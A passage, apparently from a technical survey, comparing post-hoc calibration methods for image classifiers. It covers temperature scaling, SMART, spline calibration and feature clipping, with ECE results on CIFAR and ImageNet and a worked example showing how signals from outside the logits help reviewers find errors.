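5. Adjust the 49 parameters to reduce Σ π × (√(gap² + δ²) − δ), where π is a bin's share of the predictions and δ = 0.001 rounds off the sharp corner of the absolute value at zero.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 on small batches. In use, only the first three steps remain.

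With two classes, a temperature T(m) chosen freely for each margin m can match confidence to accuracy wherever accuracy exceeds 50%. In the earlier example, where accuracy fell from 95% at margin 4 to 80% at margin 12, the required temperatures are 1.4 and 8.7. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, SMART learned a temperature that rose almost linearly with the margin. Such a rise limits the scaled margin, m/T. For example, if T = 1 + 0.2m, m/T stays below 5 however large m becomes. For ViT-B/16, the learned curve was U-shaped.

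Guo, Tao and colleagues used 5,000 calibration images for each CIFAR dataset and 10,000 for ImageNet. The table shows ECE averaged over five runs.

| Network and data | No scaling | One T | One T per class | Parameterized | Spline | SMART |
|--|--|--|--|--|--|--|
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 4.3% | 1.4% | 0.8% | 1.1% | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 17.5% | 5.6% | 3.7% | 2.0% | 3.5% | 1.4% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 3.7% | 2.2% | 2.2% | 1.0% | 0.6% | 0.5% |
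| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 5.6% | 3.6% | 4.7% | 1.2% | 0.9% | 0.5% |
| ResNet-50, sketches | 22.3% | 2.1% | 1.5% | 1.7% | 9.8% | 0.9% |

Spline calibration fits a smooth curve from confidence to accuracy. On ImageNet, its calibration error was close to SMART's, and both were near the roughly 0.4% that sampling noise would produce on 40,000 test images. SMART's advantage over a single temperature is much larger than 0.4%. Fitting SMART on ImageNet took 23 seconds, compared with 2 seconds for a single temperature and over 17 minutes for parameterized scaling.

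Much of the gain for transformers depends on the loss. Parameterized scaling with ordinary NLL left ViT-B/16 with an ECE of 5.7%, no better than before scaling, whereas with SMART's loss the ECE was 0.8%. However, a low ECE does not guarantee better probabilities. For a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-100 with focal loss, SMART cut ECE from 5.2% to 0.6%, but NLL rose slightly, from 0.875 to 0.881.

The results also leave some doubt about how well SMART handles small calibration sets and shifted data. Guo, Tao and colleagues describe it as effective with as few as 50 labelled images, but also report that every method struggled with the smallest sets. The sketch results are hard to interpret because the single temperature must have been fitted on similar images, as noted earlier, yet a spline fitted on sketches should not have an ECE of almost 10% on other sketches. The comparison may therefore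 mix methods fitted on different data. Guo, Tao and colleagues acknowledge that SMART can get worse on data for which it has no calibration examples.

Published scores for the same method can also differ widely. For a CIFAR-100 ResNet-50 with an initial ECE of 17.5%, Guo, Tao and colleagues report an ECE of 2.0% after parameterized scaling. *Feature Clipping for Uncertainty Calibration* (Tao, Dong and Xu, 2025) reports 5.6%, barely better than its 5.7% for a single temperature. Flexible methods leave more room for differences in fitting, so a ranking from one study may not hold in another.

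### What no function of the logits can do

All these corrections give the same confidence to inputs with the same logits z, which is the limit described earlier for grouping loss. Using an additional signal s lowers the best achievable expected NLL by I(Y; s | z), the mutual information between the true class Y and s given the logits, which is zero if s adds no information about Y beyond z.

In the earlier two-class example with equal margins, 80% of inputs are easy (99% accuracy) and 20% are hard (60%). The table adds a flag that marks 80% of the hard inputs and 20% of the easy ones. In the last column, a person reviews 200 of every 1,000 inputs, starting with the lowest-confidence predictions.

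| Information used | Calibrated confidence | NLL | Errors reviewed, out of 88 |
|--|--|--|--|
| Logits only | 0.91 for all | 0.30 | 18 |
| Logits and flag | 0.80 if flagged, 0.97 otherwise | 0.26 | 41 |
| Logits and true group | 0.60 if hard, 0.99 if easy | 0.18 | 80 |

Confidence is perfectly calibrated in all three rows, so ECE is zero. Even the imperfect flag more than doubles the number of errors the reviewer sees.

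In practice, two images rarely have identical logits in all classes. The lower-ranked logits may contain useful information that the margin leaves out, but learning to extract it takes data. When Guo, Tao and colleagues gave their temperature network all the logits instead of the margin, ECE on ImageNet was slightly higher for all five networks they compared.

### Signals from outside the logits

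The features in a network's last hidden layer contain more information than the logits. Suppose a class's logit is the sum of five features. Feature values of 10, 0, 0, 0, 0 and 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 both give a logit of 10. Capping every feature at 2 lowers the first logit to 2 and leaves the second at 10.

Tao, Dong and Xu cap the network's feature values, a method they call feature clipping. They found that, among predictions a ResNet-50 made with confidence above 0.95, about 30% of features had clearly higher average values on errors than on correct predictions. Their method limits every feature to the range from −c to c and recalculates the logits. They choose c to minimise NLL on the calibration set. Like temperature scaling, the method has one parameter, but it can change predictions. In their CIFAR tests, accuracy changed by at most about 0.2 percentage points.

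Clipping gave a lower ECE than temperature scaling in nine of ten combinations of network and dataset. On CIFAR-100, for example, clipping reduced the ResNet-50's ECE to 4.0%, compared with 5.7% for temperature scaling. The exception was a DenseNet on ImageNet, where the ECE was 3.1% after clipping and 1.7% after temperature scaling. Clipping barely helped a large vision transformer, whose ECE fell from 5.2% to 5.0%.

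Tao, Dong and Xu also report that clipping raised average entropy much more on confident errors (from 0.08 to 0.57) than on confident correct predictions (from 0.003 to 0.15). But the errors were less certain to begin with, so a single temperature applied to all predictions could account for much of the difference. In a two-class network with the same starting entropies, a temperature of 2.5 would raise them to about 0.44 and 0.17.

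Guo, Tao and colleagues compared clipping with two other methods that use features. ProCal corrects confidence according to an input's distance from other data. Group calibration learns groups of inputs from their features and calibrates each group separately.

| Network and data | One T | Distance (ProCal) | Feature groups | Clipping | Margin only (SMART) |
|--|--|--|--|--|--|
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 1.4% | 4.2% | 1.4% | 1.7% | 0.8% |
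| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 5.6% | 9.7% | 5.7% | 2.9% | 1.4% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 2.2% | 1.1% | 2.4% | 1.7% | 0.5% |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 3.6% | 1.0% | 4.4% | 5.7% | 0.5% |

Distance helped on ImageNet but did worse than a single temperature on both CIFAR datasets. No method that used features matched SMART, which uses only the logits. But ECE is a poor test of a signal from outside the logits, because such a signal can make errors much easier to find without changing ECE, as in the last example. A fair test would use NLL or AUROC.

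The best evidence for improving AUROC is for methods that use disagreement among several predictions. In Rabanser and Papernot's experiments, averaging five separately trained networks improved the ranking most, but training and running five networks takes much more compute than using one. Disagreement can also be measured by running one network on altered copies of an image, and this signal made deferral far more useful in Maganti's retinal study.

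Earlier layers may help identify the final classifier's confident mistakes with less computation, since Wang and Zhang found that these layers retain more information about the image. However, Wang and Zhang tested classifiers built on these layers only as replacements for the final classifier.
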